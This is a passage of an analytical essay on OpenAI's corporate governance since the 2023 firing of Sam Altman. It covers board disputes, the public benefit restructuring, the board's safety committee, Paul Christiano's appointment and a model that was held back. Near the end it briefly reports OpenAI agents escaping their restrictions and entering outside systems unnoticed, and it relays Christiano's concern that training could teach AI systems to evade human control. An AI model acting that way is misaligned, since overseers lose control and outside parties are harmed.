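The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that OpenAI was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". That is an exaggeration, because the old board initially kept Altman from regaining his board seat, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. The employees' threat to resign may also have been partly a bluff. Signing a letter is easy, and nobody found out how many signatories would have left.

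Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments therefore need to regulate AI. According to The Decoder, they also accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

These two complaints support different remedies. If Altman was the main problem, a company with a more honest chief executive might govern itself well. If money was the main problem, replacing Altman would not have helped for long. Toner and McCauley also had a personal stake in the argument about money, because if no board could have won, the defeat wasn't their fault.

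Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who had taken over, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the claim that safety concerns had made the firing necessary and cited the outside review, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". But they had worked with him for only six months, when he had every reason to behave well. Even if they were right about him, the argument about profit would still stand.

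People who accept that argument disagree about what should replace self-governance. According to OODA Loop, Toner recommended in a 2024 talk that companies report AI incidents and collect data on what went wrong, as investigators do after plane crashes. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas were as troubled by the board's power as by its defeat. They found it alarming that four people who had barely explained themselves had so much power over a company and, to some extent, everyone else. They wanted a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity.

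Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Such a committee could still face a threat of mass resignation. The threat would be weaker if every AI developer had to follow the same rule, because employees couldn't escape it by changing jobs. But a law that applied only to start-ups would not have covered Microsoft, where OpenAI's staff were threatening to go.

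### Why one case can't settle the argument

Most of the directors who fired Altman feared what AI could do. They were also inexperienced, worked in secret, and faced opponents with billions of dollars at stake. Any one of these factors could explain the staff revolt. Khosla could read the staff's letter as a rejection of the directors' ideology, since its signers denied that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Newton could attribute it to the directors telling the staff nothing, and Marcus to the share sale.

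Separating these explanations would require other cases. If a board with no particular fear of AI fired a popular founder just before a share sale and also lost, that would suggest money mattered more than ideology. If a board worried about AI gave its reasons on the first day and survived, Newton's complaint about silence would look much stronger.

Fan and Nguyen cite press reports from the Saturday that the board already wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. If those anonymous reports were right, the pressure was working before Microsoft made its offer, so the offer strengthened the revolt but did not start it. It is unclear from them whether the staff were angry about the silence or worried about their shares, and many were probably both.

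### OpenAI's governance since 2023

Fortune (2023) called the new board "more favorable" to Altman, who regained his seat in March 2024. Sacks also eventually got part of the conversion he had asked for. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company with shareholders that must also consider a stated public purpose), but the foundation still controls it.

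OpenAI at first planned to end the charity's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The OpenAI Foundation credits the two offices, which reviewed the restructuring for a year, with strengthening its governance. This gives some support to Toner and McCauley, because a state attorney general, unlike the old board, doesn't have to back down when a company's employees threaten to resign.

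The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. It can hold back one model without starting a fight over who runs the company, so this power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman. The committee is less independent than it could be because Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's.

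In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve themselves rapidly while developers still trained them to get as much reward as they can, which could teach them to evade human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

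Anyone who agreed with Khosla in 2023 should have expected OpenAI to keep a person like this well away from its board. Sacks had gone further and predicted on his podcast that the failed firing would be the "nail in the coffin" for effective altruism. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that scores the podcast's forecasts, marked this one wrong because Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was still expanding.

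Christiano's appointment suggests that by 2026 OpenAI's leaders didn't share Khosla's view of how companies should be run, though it doesn't refute that view. They may also have wanted to reassure the public. Сизов reported that OpenAI was under scrutiny because its AI agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Christiano also has less power than Toner had, because he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

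A committee of specialists with a defined job is an improvement for those who, like Newton, thought the old board had mainly been inept. It is less clear that the new directors explain themselves any better. Kolter had not commented publicly on the escapes by the time Christiano joined.

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). If a pessimistic version of Marcus's argument were right, OpenAI would have released the model. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one of its top safety and policy executives had left in July (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

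However, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) presented the decision as the company's own choice. The decision also came during a wider industry push to slow down, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), so holding the model back may have been good business. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the committee could stop a release that Altman and the investors wanted. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.
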